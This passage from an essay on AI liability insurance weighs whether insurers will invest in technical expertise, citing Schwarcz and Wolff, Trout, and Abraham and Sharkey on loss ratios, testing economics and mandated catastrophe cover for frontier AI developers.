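- A specialist that tested every quarter, on the first day of January, April, July and October, might have tested the old model on the morning of April 1. It would not have found the weakness until July.
- A reinsurer's team that evaluated the agent once, before signing, would have found it at renewal.
- Usage data would have revealed the new version at once, but not that it was easier to trick. They would have missed the change altogether if the company had moved to another supplier that shared no data.
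- A pool covering 2,000 similar companies on the same model would have recorded about 15 leaks between April and June instead of the usual five. That is a clear warning, but only after ten extra leaks, and claims often take months to reach an insurer.
- A developers' mutual might have known about the weakness before April 1. It would have had no contract with the refund company, though, and a $10 million leak is far too small for a mutual that covers catastrophes.

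Usage data and a prompt retest work well together here, because one shows when to look and the other shows what has changed.

### Whether insurers will pay for expertise

Schwarcz and Wolff expect that most insurers won't invest in technical expertise, because those competing in a fast-growing market will tend to save the money. They add that AI losses are spread across many kinds of policy, which gives an insurer fewer chances to build up expertise in a single product. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the Shostack + Friends security blog, contends that cyber insurers have mispriced their policies because they generally don't know what causes serious losses. It predicts that no customer of AI insurance will ever see a payout. That prediction is surely too strong, since an insurer that never paid claims would soon lose its customers to a competitor that did.

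Competition can reward expertise as well as punish it. Suppose two applicants look alike, but one has an expected loss of $100,000 and the other $300,000. Most insurers would charge each of them $200,000. One insurer spends $20,000 testing each applicant, turns down the careless one and offers the careful one a policy for $150,000. It expects to make

$150,000 − $100,000 − $40,000 = $10,000.

An insurer that skips testing and charges the careless company $200,000 expects to lose $100,000, which is more than testing costs. But if an insurer tests the careful company and quotes it $150,000, the company's broker can show that quote to a rival, which then offers $140,000 without testing anyone. The first insurer has spent $40,000 on testing and sold nothing. If every insurer foresees this, none will test. The applicant could instead pay for a certificate that all insurers accept, which would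 solve the problem, but the applicant would then be choosing its own examiner.

Trout and colleagues cite figures from the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in America. The quarter of these groups with the lowest loss ratios paid out 29% of premiums on average, more than 20 percentage points below the market. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that careful selection of clients and help with security pay off.

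These figures are weaker than they look because each quartile contains only about five groups, sorted by their results, so the best quartile would beat the market even if luck explained everything. The case would be stronger if the same insurers had the best results every year. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging higher premiums. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. That fits their argument, but businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

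Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more useful for predicting what will happen, because it sets out when insurers tend to reduce harm. The first condition is that companies would take too little care without insurance, since otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. The other conditions concern the client, the risk, the insurer and the market.

| Condition | Do frontier developers meet it? |
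|---|---|
| Without insurance, companies take too little care | Probably, because they are racing one another and their rivals share the benefits of safety research |
| The clients are few, large and able to supply good information | Yes, if they are willing to supply it |
| The insurer could lose enough to make studying the risk worthwhile | Rarely, at today's limits |
| The danger is recognised and changes slowly enough to study | Partly, since experts have named many dangers but the technology changes every few months |
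| Claims follow soon after the harm, and criminals play little part | Doubtful for attacks that use AI, and for harms that take years to appear |
| The law is stable and makes clear who must pay | No |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, ideally as a mutual | Not yet, for catastrophes |
| Rivals can't easily take the benefit of an insurer's safety work | No, in an ordinary competitive market |

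People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage would exceed that threshold as a single policy, but might not if it were split into 30 shares of $10 million. Trout describes a similar pattern in research on pollution, where insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm.

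The legal condition matters because a liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by defending lawsuits better. To decide whether a company was negligent, courts often compare its conduct with common practice in its industry. Trout acknowledges that an insurer covering the whole industry might prefer to keep that practice lax. A law that made developers pay for certain disasters regardless of fault would remove that incentive.

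Because so many conditions are missing, Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this expertise by itself. He would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them use a captive insurer to provide it. The developers could form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make ordinary insurers cover them through a joint pool. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6 to 10% of the limit each year. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. Insurers probably wouldn't sell that much voluntarily, so Trout wants the government to be able to force them.

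Schwarcz and Wolff have a good reply to part of this. An insurer with a lot at stake will want to demand the right safeguards, but there is little agreement on which ones work, so it might settle for symbolic ones that look good in court. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report incidents and carry out audits and tests, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties. Trout answers that insurers can insist on particular protections even when they can't price each company's technology, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication. But it took an expensive wave of ransomware to get cyber insurers to do this, which supports the sceptics.

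Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the market needs less help. They predict that affirmative AI cover will grow from today's "tiny bits" much as cyber insurance did. Even if they are right about the growth, the market could still need help, because cyber insurance grew for years while most insurers still set premiums by revenue and industry.
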